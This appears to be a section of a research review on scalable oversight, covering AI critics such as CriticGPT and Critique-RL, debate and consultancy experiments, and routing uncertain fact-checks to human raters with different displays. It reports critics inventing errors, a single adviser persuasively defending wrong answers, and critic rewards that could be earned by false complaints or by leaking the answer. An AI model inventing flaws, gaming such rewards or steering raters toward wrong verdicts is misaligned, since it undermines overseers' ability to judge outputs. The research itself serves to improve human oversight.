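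The table gives the results when both the critic and the actor came from Qwen2.5-7B. "Imitation" means a critic trained only on example critiques. The last column shows how accurate a critic would be if it gave every answer the same verdict, whichever is more often right. This figure is calculated from the actor's accuracy without a critic.

| Dataset | Actor alone | Actor with imitation critic | Actor with Critique-RL | Verdicts, imitation | Verdicts, Critique-RL | Same verdict every time |
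|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 85.2% | 54.3% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 75.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 79.4% | 90.4% | 75.7% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 63.4% | 59.5% | 65.8% | 68.7% | 78.1% | 63.4% |

On AQuA, the imitation critic lowered the actor's accuracy, because the actor changed more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected. On GSM8K, 79.4% of that critic's verdicts were right, only slightly better than the 75.7% it would have scored by calling every answer correct. Critique-RL did better than the imitation critic on all three datasets, although it raised the actor's accuracy on AQuA by only 2.4 points.

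Both stages improved accuracy. With a smaller model on MATH, the actor reached 48.6% with the full method, 47.6% without the first stage and 45.9% without the second. The gains varied on datasets that the critic had not trained on. With the larger model, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7% on simple word problems, but only from 19.4% to 21.4% on questions that required theorems.

*ProCrit* (2026) combines similar rewards to train a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts with images. The critic earns one reward for scoring correct answers higher than incorrect ones. It earns another only if its feedback visibly improves a second model's answer, which discourages generic advice.

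These rewards depend on the answer the actor gives after reading a critique, not on whether the critique's claims are true. A false complaint might lead the actor to the right answer just by making it try again. The critic could also solve the problem and tell the actor the answer without explaining what was wrong with the first attempt. Both critiques would earn a reward, though neither would help a rater confirm that the original answer contained an error.

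## Reviewing responses with a critic's help

A rater who receives a critique has to decide which of its comments are true and which of those matter. Before scoring the response, the rater also has to look for flaws that the critic missed.

### Checking a critique point by point

In one example from McAleese and colleagues, a person answered a request for two Python functions, one to encrypt a string and one to decrypt it, using a library called PyCryptodome. CriticGPT objected that the code imports the library under the name `Crypto`, which can clash with an outdated library. It also objected that the code discards the authentication tag, a short value used to check whether anyone has altered the encrypted message. The researchers note that at least one of CriticGPT's comments describes an invented error, but they do not say which.

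A rater could handle the critique like this:

| Point | Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The import name can clash with another library | Read the library's documentation | The clash arises only if both libraries are installed, and the import works as written | Reject |
| The code discards the authentication tag | Encrypt a message, change one byte, decrypt it | The altered message decrypts without an error | Keep, but edit the vague warning about "potential security breaches" to describe this |
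| (Not in the critique) | Encrypt an ordinary Python string | The function stops with an error, because the library accepts only bytes | Add |

The flaw the rater adds is the most serious, because the function fails on what the user wanted to encrypt. Someone who checked only CriticGPT's comments would have missed it.

In McAleese and colleagues' experiment, raters opened a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded comments or added their own.

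### Suggested critiques for summaries

Saunders and colleagues showed raters a question about a text and a summary that answered it. Raters started with an empty form and had to list as many different flaws in the summary as possible, reading only as much of the text as necessary. Assisted raters also saw up to eight critiques from the model beside the form, sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was. They could click a button to copy a critique into the form and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

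With a critic's help, raters found the intended flaws in misleading summaries 45% of the time, up from 27% without it. Their criticisms were not noticeably less valid, and they rated model-written summaries lower.

Most of the additional criticisms were about minor flaws, and more were about omissions than inaccuracies. Raters also found somewhat more major and critical flaws. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the criticisms were fairly unimportant, so the lower ratings may partly reflect small complaints that raters would otherwise have ignored.

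Assisted raters listed about 50% more flaws in total than unassisted raters. They took about as many flaws from the model as unassisted raters found alone, so they wrote only about half as many criticisms of their own. They may still have looked just as carefully, since the model may already have made the points they would have written.

In an earlier trial, the researchers varied the number of suggestions.

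| Suggested critiques | Flaws listed per summary | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.26 |

Raters listed more flaws with eight suggestions from the critic than with four, and using eight took them no longer than working alone. But the counts include any listed flaws that were not real.

The researchers also tried highlighting quotations that supported each critique. This saved raters a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Simply highlighting the longest stretches of wording that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

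Raters in RLHF often compare responses instead of listing flaws, and the evidence that critiques help with comparisons is weaker. Saunders and colleagues first tested critiques on comparisons by measuring how closely a single rater matched the combined judgement of five unassisted raters. Critiques written by people brought the rater significantly closer to this reference, but the improvement with model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance. The reference was also imperfect, because five unassisted raters can all miss the same flaw. The researchers dropped this test because it needed too much labelling to detect an effect.

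### What raters and CriticGPT achieved together

McAleese and colleagues compared code critiques from unassisted raters, from CriticGPT alone and from raters who started with CriticGPT's comments. The code came from ordinary ChatGPT answers in which earlier raters had found errors.

Raters with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than raters without it, leaving out fewer clear and severe problems. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than those CriticGPT wrote alone. They contained fewer invented errors and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those of unassisted raters.

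The raters' main contribution was to remove bad comments. A developer could also make CriticGPT more cautious by choosing shorter critiques, but it would then miss more real problems. Raters working with CriticGPT produced fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone did at any equally comprehensive setting.

OpenAI's announcement *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people who review code with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure comes from a comparison of critiques. Another rater read critiques of the same answer without knowing who had written them, and preferred the assisted rater's critique to the unassisted rater's 60.4% of the time. The figure would be about 50% if the critiques did not differ in quality. It does not measure how many bugs the reviewers found or how accurately they rated the code.

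CriticGPT's own critiques beat those of unassisted raters 62.8% of the time, compared with 60% for critiques by assisted raters. The uncertainty ranges overlap (60.5% to 65.1% for CriticGPT, 58.0% to 62.8% for assisted raters), so the experiment does not establish whether assisted raters or CriticGPT alone did better overall.

McAleese and colleagues assume that helping raters catch more problems will produce better ratings. They tested this assumption more directly with hard competition programming problems, whose solutions could be checked with a set of tests. Raters saw one passing and one failing solution, each with a critique, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running code. The critiques did not significantly help them choose correctly.

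The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage. To find pairs that raters would struggle to tell apart, they had to sample many solutions, but they sampled only one critique for each. They also used an early critic without the search procedure that improved the later version. Newer critics might do better, but model-written critiques brought no clear improvement in either experiment where raters chose between two responses.

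### Starting from a completed form

When a form already contains comments, raters may stay too close to them, which psychologists call anchoring. A false comment remains by default, and to delete it the rater must notice the mistake and feel confident enough to overrule the critic. A flaw that the critic missed also stays out of the review unless the rater looks for it.

McAleese and colleagues' results are consistent with some anchoring. Suppose a critic catches 70% of severe flaws, a rater working alone catches 30%, and the two succeed or fail independently. If the rater reviewed the code just as carefully and added every new finding to the critic's, together they would catch

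1 − (0.3 × 0.7) = 79%

In the experiment, raters with CriticGPT were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. They may have stopped searching because the form looked complete. CriticGPT may also have already caught most of the flaws that raters could find, or raters may have deleted some correct comments along with the false ones. Raters did not accept every comment, since they often deleted some.

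The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because no group reviewed the code before seeing the critique. Reviewing first would let raters search for errors independently, but it would lengthen reviews that already took around fifty minutes. A quicker alternative is to give raters an empty form with suggestions beside it, as Saunders and colleagues did, so that a false comment enters the review only if the rater chooses it.

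OpenAI acknowledges that its raters sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing problems that a critic invented. A developer could test the two forms by giving separate groups the same critiques, with a few false comments planted in them, and counting how many end up in the reviews. The test should also count the real flaws that raters report but the critiques missed.

### A second review of "flawless" answers

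McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to recheck ChatGPT answers that had been rated "flawless". Raters substantially downgraded 24% of the answers it flagged, compared with 6% when a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques.

This does not show that reading the critiques made raters four times as likely to notice a flaw, because the two groups of answers were different. CriticGPT selected the answers in the first group, so if it can distinguish good answers from bad ones at all, that group will contain more bad answers, whether or not raters read the critiques.

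An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers, and a second rater working without critiques would downgrade 60 of them, or 6%. CriticGPT flags 250 answers, including all 60. Even if raters then ignored the critiques, they would downgrade 60 of the 250, or 24%, so the entire gap between 6% and 24% would come from the selection of answers.

The critiques probably also helped by pointing out flaws that a second rater would have missed. A developer could measure this by taking only the answers that the critic flagged, showing the critique to a random half of the raters, and comparing the two halves. The answers would also need gold labels to separate real errors from invented ones.

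CriticGPT was trained to criticise code, yet it led raters to hundreds of errors in these tasks, most of which did not involve code. When the researchers prioritised answers whose critiques the reward model scored highly, raters were more likely to find a problem and saw fewer problems invented by the critic.

### The trouble with hearing one side

A critic that only looks for faults gives the rater no arguments against its complaints. When CriticGPT complained that the `startswith()` function opened files only for reading, a defender of the response could have replied that the user never asked to write to them. Without a defender, the rater has to think of this reply, which a rater who knows little about the subject might not do.

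A rater can also question an assistant. Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people discuss questions with an AI assistant before answering them. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and QuALITY, a set of reading questions about long texts. According to McAleese and colleagues' summary, people and the assistant together were more accurate than either was alone.

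But an assistant can also defend a mistake, and the rater then has to find the truth by questioning it. Researchers study this with a set-up called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after three rounds of discussion with GPT-4o. Half the participants held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones.

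Overall accuracy barely changed with a single adviser, falling from 61.4% to 60.0%, because large effects in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Readers can calculate these effects from the paper's detailed results.

| Adviser's position | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 61% | 37% |

A single adviser thus helped people about as much when it was right as it harmed them when it was wrong.

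### How debate adds a defence

In a debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers and can reply to each other. When there is only one response to review, one debater can attack it while the other defends it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Michael, Mahdi and colleagues explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that debate should favour the truth as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

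Early tests with people were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both did not help people who had not read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about equally well with or without the arguments.

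Michael and colleagues had better results with longer, interactive debates. Their debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story. The raters had not read it and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. Raters could ask questions and chose when to stop. They picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single human adviser. Debates also took fewer rounds, averaging 2.7 compared with 4.0 for conversations with an adviser.

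The error analysis suggests why an opponent helped. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the rater failed to get key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. Of the mistakes in debates, 46% involved the honest debater leaving out important evidence, and 33% involved the rater ending the debate too soon. The researchers introduced the single-adviser condition partway through the study, so practice or differences between participants may account for some of the ten-point gap.

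When GPT-4 played the debaters and the adviser, debate's advantage over a single adviser disappeared. Raters were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after talking to a single adviser, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent's arguments. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Raters were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. These results come from a 2023 model, and a more persuasive adviser would probably be more dangerous.

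*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024 which suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have evidence that the rater cannot see. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped on reading questions when the text was hidden from the rater. Kenton and colleagues, who had weaker AI raters judge stronger models, found little or no benefit when the rater could see all the information. People who rate a response can usually see all of it, so their situation is often closer to Kenton's study, but it is closer to Khan's when the sources are too long to read.

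In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Participants with mainstream views scored 71.1% after a debate and 55.9% after talking to a single adviser. Sceptical participants scored 69.0% and 64.3% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These comparisons assume an adviser that is wrong half the time, which makes debate look better than it would against a good assistant. With the accuracy rates from the study, people who listen to an adviser that is right 90% of the time would score

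0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37% ≈ 79%

This is nine points higher than after a debate. The single adviser would outperform debate whenever it was right more than about 70% of the time. But people would catch only 37% of its mistakes, while debate would catch almost twice as many if it remained 70% accurate on those claims. The calculation assumes that people trust a usually reliable adviser no more than they trusted this one, which is probably optimistic.

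### Whether the reply matters

In a debate, the rater hears both sides, and each side can answer the other. Most of the benefit may come from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", in which an AI rater hears an adviser for each answer but the advisers do not respond to each other. On easy questions, the rater was right 82.5% of the time with debate and 82.2% with double consultancy. The gap was larger on hard questions, at 65.7% to 62.0%. The rater was equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates.

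Elasky and colleagues found something similar when AI raters judged answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer and defended it, while a critic decided whether to agree. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the rater's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. The raters accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Further rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

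Debate had no effect in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the rater at judging answers and the rater did less of its own checking. In one of these pairings, the rater verified the answer in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise mostly summarised what the critic had written.

The study used only AI raters, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. But it suggests an inexpensive test that a developer can run before full debates, measuring whether the critic judges answers more accurately than raters do alone and whether raters still check the answer after reading its critique. If both are true, a single critique may provide most of the benefit of a full debate.

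## Choosing which items raters get and what the assistant shows

A developer with an AI that can check responses has to decide which items raters should judge and how much of the AI's work they should see. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied both decisions together and found that the best display depends on which items raters receive.

Their raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and had no special training in fact-checking. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk from early in the project, Bridgers (2024) said the AI was better at fact-checking than these raters but worse than experts.

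### How the assistant checks a sentence

The assistant is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers fine-tuned on fact-checks written by people. It checks each sentence in five steps.

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, copied word for word, with links to their sources.
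4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim is.

The paper illustrates this with a sentence saying that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. The assistant splits it into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs. It quotes one source that says adults need 40 mg a day and another that says 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg. It then explains that this is more than the daily need and marks the sentence accurate.

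The model does this 50 times for each sentence. Software discards the attempts that break the required format, which leaves about 33 on average. The AI's verdict is the most common one among the remaining attempts, and its confidence is the share of those attempts with that verdict.

Suppose 33 attempts remain, and the AI judges the sentence accurate in 20 of them. Its verdict is "accurate", with a confidence of 20/33, or 0.61. Confidence can't fall below 0.5 because there are only two verdicts. These scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning that the AI's confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

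### Sending uncertain items to raters

Jain and colleagues used the AI's verdict when the confidence score was above 0.62. Otherwise, they sent the item to raters and used the majority verdict. The sentence with 20 matching attempts would go to raters, while one with 21 out of 33 (0.64) would not.

In the first wave of experiments, 475 people rated all 1,918 sentences without assistance. The table shows how they compared with the AI. The study reports the percentages for all sentences and for the uncertain ones, and the other figures follow from them.

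| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Majority of raters right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 1,513 (92%) | about 1,346 (82%) |
| 0.62 or less | 280 | about 169 (60.5%) | about 200 (71.3%) |
| All | 1,918 | about 1,682 (87.7%) | about 1,546 (80.6%) |

With routing, the AI supplies 1,513 correct verdicts and the raters supply 200, for a total of 1,713 out of 1,918 (89.3%). This is 1.6 points better than the AI alone. The raters improve the result, although they are less accurate than the AI overall, because their accuracy falls much less than the AI's on the uncertain sentences. Routing also means that people need to rate only 15% of the sentences.

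But routing cannot correct errors that the AI makes with high confidence. The AI was wrong about 236 sentences, and its confidence was above the threshold on about 125 of them, so no rater would see those. Even if raters judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would reach only 93.5%.

A higher threshold would send raters more of the AI's errors, but also more sentences that the AI judges better than they do. A range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, and 0.62 was among the best. The researchers acknowledge that they chose 0.62 using the same sentences on which they report the results, so it may work slightly less well on new ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether routing works as well on other realistic tasks.

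### Comparing ten displays

In the second wave, Jain and colleagues tested what to show raters. They used the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or less, and compared the displays on the 280 that routing would send to raters. Each of the ten separate groups had about 72 people.

One group had no assistance. Another saw only the assistant's search queries and results, and a third also saw the quotations it had selected. Six groups saw combinations of quotations with reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a simple form of debate, with one full report arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. All the assisted groups read warnings that the information could be misleading.

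The next table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the displays. "No clear change" means the difference from unassisted raters' accuracy was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
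| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The study gives two accuracy figures for unassisted raters, 69.3% in its main chart and 67.3% in its statistical appendix. The table uses 67.3% because it matches the separate results for right and wrong verdicts. Quotations improved accuracy by about six points, or about four if 69.3% is correct. The 45% is calculated from the overall accuracy and the 86%.

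Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A model can find the right passages but draw the wrong conclusion from them, so showing raters the passages without the conclusion keeps the useful part.

The display with reasoning and verdicts had larger effects in both directions. Raters reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right, the best result for any display. When the AI was wrong, they did much worse than raters without assistance, and adding the confidence score did not prevent this. Raters who saw only the overall verdict and its confidence also did worse when the AI was wrong. Showing the verdict alone had no significant effect in these cases, although the result was close to significant.

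The evidence that verdicts with reasoning cause harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. If quotations had no effect, a difference as large as the one observed would occur about 2.3% of the time. But the researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted group. If none of the displays worked and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one would produce a result this unlikely. For the harm from verdicts with reasoning, the corresponding single-test probability was below 0.1%, so that result would remain convincing after adjusting for the nine comparisons.

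Debate may have failed partly because of how the researchers built it. They had not trained the model to argue for both sides. Raters also had to read twice as much text as with the next longest display, and some probably ignored it. The two reports did not reply to each other, so the study tested opposing arguments rather than a full debate.

All the displays made raters slower. Search results alone took the longest, probably because raters had to find the relevant passages themselves. Quotations also added more time than some other displays, perhaps because raters opened the links.

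The researchers then offered some raters a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three groups that received it. Unassisted raters' accuracy on sentences that the AI got wrong did rise from 61.4% to 67.1%, which suggests that they tried harder. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. With the bonus, raters who saw quotations scored 72.4% and unassisted raters 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Quotations may therefore help less when raters are already making an effort.

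### Why the best display depends on routing

Without routing, more of the verdicts that raters saw would have been right, so showing reasoning and verdicts might have looked better than showing quotations.

Suppose raters respond to each display as they did on the 280 uncertain sentences. If the AI is right on a share a of the items, their accuracy is

with quotations: 79.3% × a + 64% × (1 − a)

with reasoning and verdicts: 86% × a + 45% × (1 − a)

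At the AI's overall accuracy of 87.7%, raters would score 77% with quotations and 81% with reasoning and verdicts. On the uncertain sentences, where the AI is right 60.5% of the time, they would score 73% with quotations and 70% with reasoning and verdicts. The two displays would lead to the same score when the AI is right about 74% of the time.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts on the easier items would still be a mistake, because the AI alone would score 87.7%. In this calculation, the AI alone is more accurate than raters with either display once it is right more than about 76% of the time. Reasoning and verdicts, the more persuasive display, therefore have an advantage over quotations mainly on items that do not need a rater. The exact figures could differ on easier items, where raters would probably also be more accurate.

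Earlier work shows the same trade-off on items that had not been routed. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, to leave room for each to correct the other. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting of the words or phrases behind the answer (for reviews) or a short written argument (for logic questions).

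On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. Assisted people also beat both the AI and unassisted people on the other two tasks. But adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

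The book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about five points more accurate than those who saw only the answer and confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes taught them to distrust the AI. Raters are unlikely to learn this from subtle errors, especially since people who rate responses for training rarely find out which of their verdicts were wrong, whereas participants in the experiment received feedback after every item.

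Showing the AI's answer with its confidence worked well for Bansal and colleagues but not for Jain and colleagues. Routing may explain part of the difference. If raters see every item, they can use the confidence score to decide when to check more carefully. After routing, every item they see has a confidence between 0.5 and 0.62, so the score is little help in deciding which verdicts to trust. The AI was also less accurate than the raters on these items.

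Another drawback of showing raters a confident verdict is that they may make less effort, as people did when they saw confident AI predictions in an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). People also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, partly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Both findings support letting a reliable AI decide alone on items where it is confident, because a rater who sees its verdict may neither check the item properly nor make good use of the advice.

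### How much of the 91.3% came from assistance

The second wave had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran another round in which 264 people saw search results and quotations. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences, and the majority was right on 84.5%. When these majority verdicts replaced the AI's on these sentences, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% using the unassisted ratings from the first wave.

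The two-point difference was statistically significant, but the assisted raters may also have had more practice, and the researchers did not run an unassisted group at the same time.

In the third wave, assisted and unassisted groups rated all 1,918 sentences during the same period. The raters came from the same pool and had gained experience from the earlier experiments and from other teams' fact-checking tasks. Individual unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3% in the second wave. This gain was about as large as the one less practised raters had got from quotations.

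With the same routing threshold and majority votes, the third wave gave these results.

| Who judged the uncertain sentences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% |
| Unassisted raters | 90.3% |
| Raters with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Raters with quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Raters with all of these and confidence | 88.9% |

Quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full display, including the confidence score, significantly reduced individual raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts without the confidence score also did slightly worse than unassisted raters, but the difference could have been due to chance.

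Practice could explain both results. Experienced raters may already know how to find the evidence the assistant would have shown them. Following its verdicts would also lower their accuracy more. On the uncertain sentences, unassisted raters were about seven points more accurate than the AI in the second wave and almost 14 points more accurate in the third.

The third wave also differed in other ways. Raters judged all the sentences, not just those the AI was unsure about, so they saw it being right more often and may have come to trust it more. People could take part in several groups, so some unassisted raters may have learned from using the assistant earlier, which would make assistance look less useful than it was.

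The third wave also does not show that practice produced all of the original two-point gain. Among less practised raters in the second wave, those with quotations did better than those without, and both groups worked at the same time. But the researchers never made the equivalent comparison for the 91.3% result. The benefit of routing is better established, because routing improved on the AI alone in the first and third waves even when raters had no assistance.

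Adding raters improved accuracy more than any change to the display. In the additional round, a majority vote raised accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 75.1% to 84.5%, but it required about six ratings per sentence. The third wave had only 3.6 ratings per sentence, which may be one reason its results with quotations fell short of 91.3%.

A developer should test the assistant again as raters gain experience, because a display that helps them in their first week could make them slower, or even less accurate, a few months later.

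### Asking for a judgement first

A developer can also try to reduce over-reliance by changing when raters see the AI's advice, for example by asking for their own judgement first.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates.

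Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence score when the AI's confidence was low. Three others were "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting the advice. In the first, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

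| How often people chose the right ingredient | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 48% of the time with cognitive forcing and 64% of the time when they saw the advice immediately. Even with cognitive forcing, they were much less accurate than people who had no AI.

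Forcing also didn't improve accuracy across all meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the gain from 8% to 27% on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points. It rose by only one point, so people must have made less use of the AI when it was right. The figures imply that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the study does not show that answering first works better than waiting or clicking a button. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Raters who dislike it might rush their first answer just to see the advice.

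Having raters judge each item before they see the assistant's advice also lets the developer measure over-reliance directly and use the unassisted verdict for routing. But it makes every item take longer, even when the advice doesn't change the rater's verdict.

Bansal and colleagues recommend testing ways to delay the AI's answer, and their results suggest that screen layout may also matter. For the reviews, they placed the AI's highlights on the text, and people more often said they used its answer as a starting point. For the logic questions, they put the AI's answer and reasoning in a separate panel, and people more often used it to check an answer they had already chosen. The tasks were very different, so the layout may not be the cause.

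### Choosing a display

Which items raters should get and what the assistant should show them depend on how accurate the AI is on those items, how experienced the raters are and how much time they have.

| Display | Reasons to use it | Reasons against it |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | Fastest, and practised raters did about as well as with quotations | Less practised raters miss errors that quotations would reveal |
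| Search results only | No measurable over-reliance | Slowest display, with no clear improvement in accuracy |
| Search results and quotations | Helped less practised raters without measurable harm when the AI was wrong | Takes longer, and stopped helping as raters improved |
| Verdict and confidence | Worked well when people and the AI were about equally accurate and saw every item | Little use after routing, when confidence is always low |
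| Reasoning and verdicts | Most helpful when the AI was right | Most harmful when it was wrong |
| Arguments for both verdicts | No measurable over-reliance | A lot to read, with no improvement in accuracy |
| Verdict after a first judgement | Less over-reliance, and a record of the rater's own view | Slower, and people still followed many wrong suggestions |

A display can also change with the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues tried an "adaptive" display that explained only the AI's preferred answer when the AI was confident, and also explained the main alternative when it was not. People agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain items, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. They still had to find the right answer themselves to benefit from doubting the AI.

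Jain and colleagues tried combining displays with routing. For example, raters saw quotations for low-confidence sentences and the full display for medium-confidence ones, while the AI judged the rest. Combining displays was no more accurate than using a single one, probably because the AI alone was already more accurate than assisted raters on medium-confidence sentences.

For raters new to a task, search results with quotations are the best-supported choice on items where the AI is unsure. The developer can keep some raters unassisted for comparison and remove the quotations once they no longer improve accuracy enough to justify the extra time.

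## Checking that assisted raters still correct the AI's mistakes

Jain and colleagues tested assistance only on fact-checking. On other tasks, researchers have found that assisted raters can be at least as accurate overall as unassisted ones while correcting fewer of the AI's mistakes.

### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and an AI performed separately and together. On average, people performed better with the AI than without it, but the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone.

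These differences are in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but the table compares people with AI to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

| Experiments | g, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |
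| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

Raters usually choose between fixed options, and the AI is often better at the task than they are. In the review, both conditions were associated with losses. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

One of the pooled experiments used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI's answer.

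Most of these experiments predate chatbots, but newer ones have similar results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and pool experiments with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included how the AI performed alone, so most of this research cannot show whether the person improved on the AI. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers' own checks were small.

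These averages compare final verdicts. A rater who is less accurate than the AI can still be valuable if the two make different mistakes and a router can pick the better verdict.

### Showing raters two likely answers

Xu and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on 1,886 items from nine datasets. The items covered expert knowledge, facts, long texts, puzzles and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. The AI was GPT-5-mini. Over 400 people recruited online answered without the study's assistance. These "unassisted" people could still search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively.

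The researchers dropped one dataset from the routing tests because the AI had almost perfect scores on it. On the 952 test items from the remaining datasets, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points better than the AI alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. Perfect routing would have reached 77.8%.

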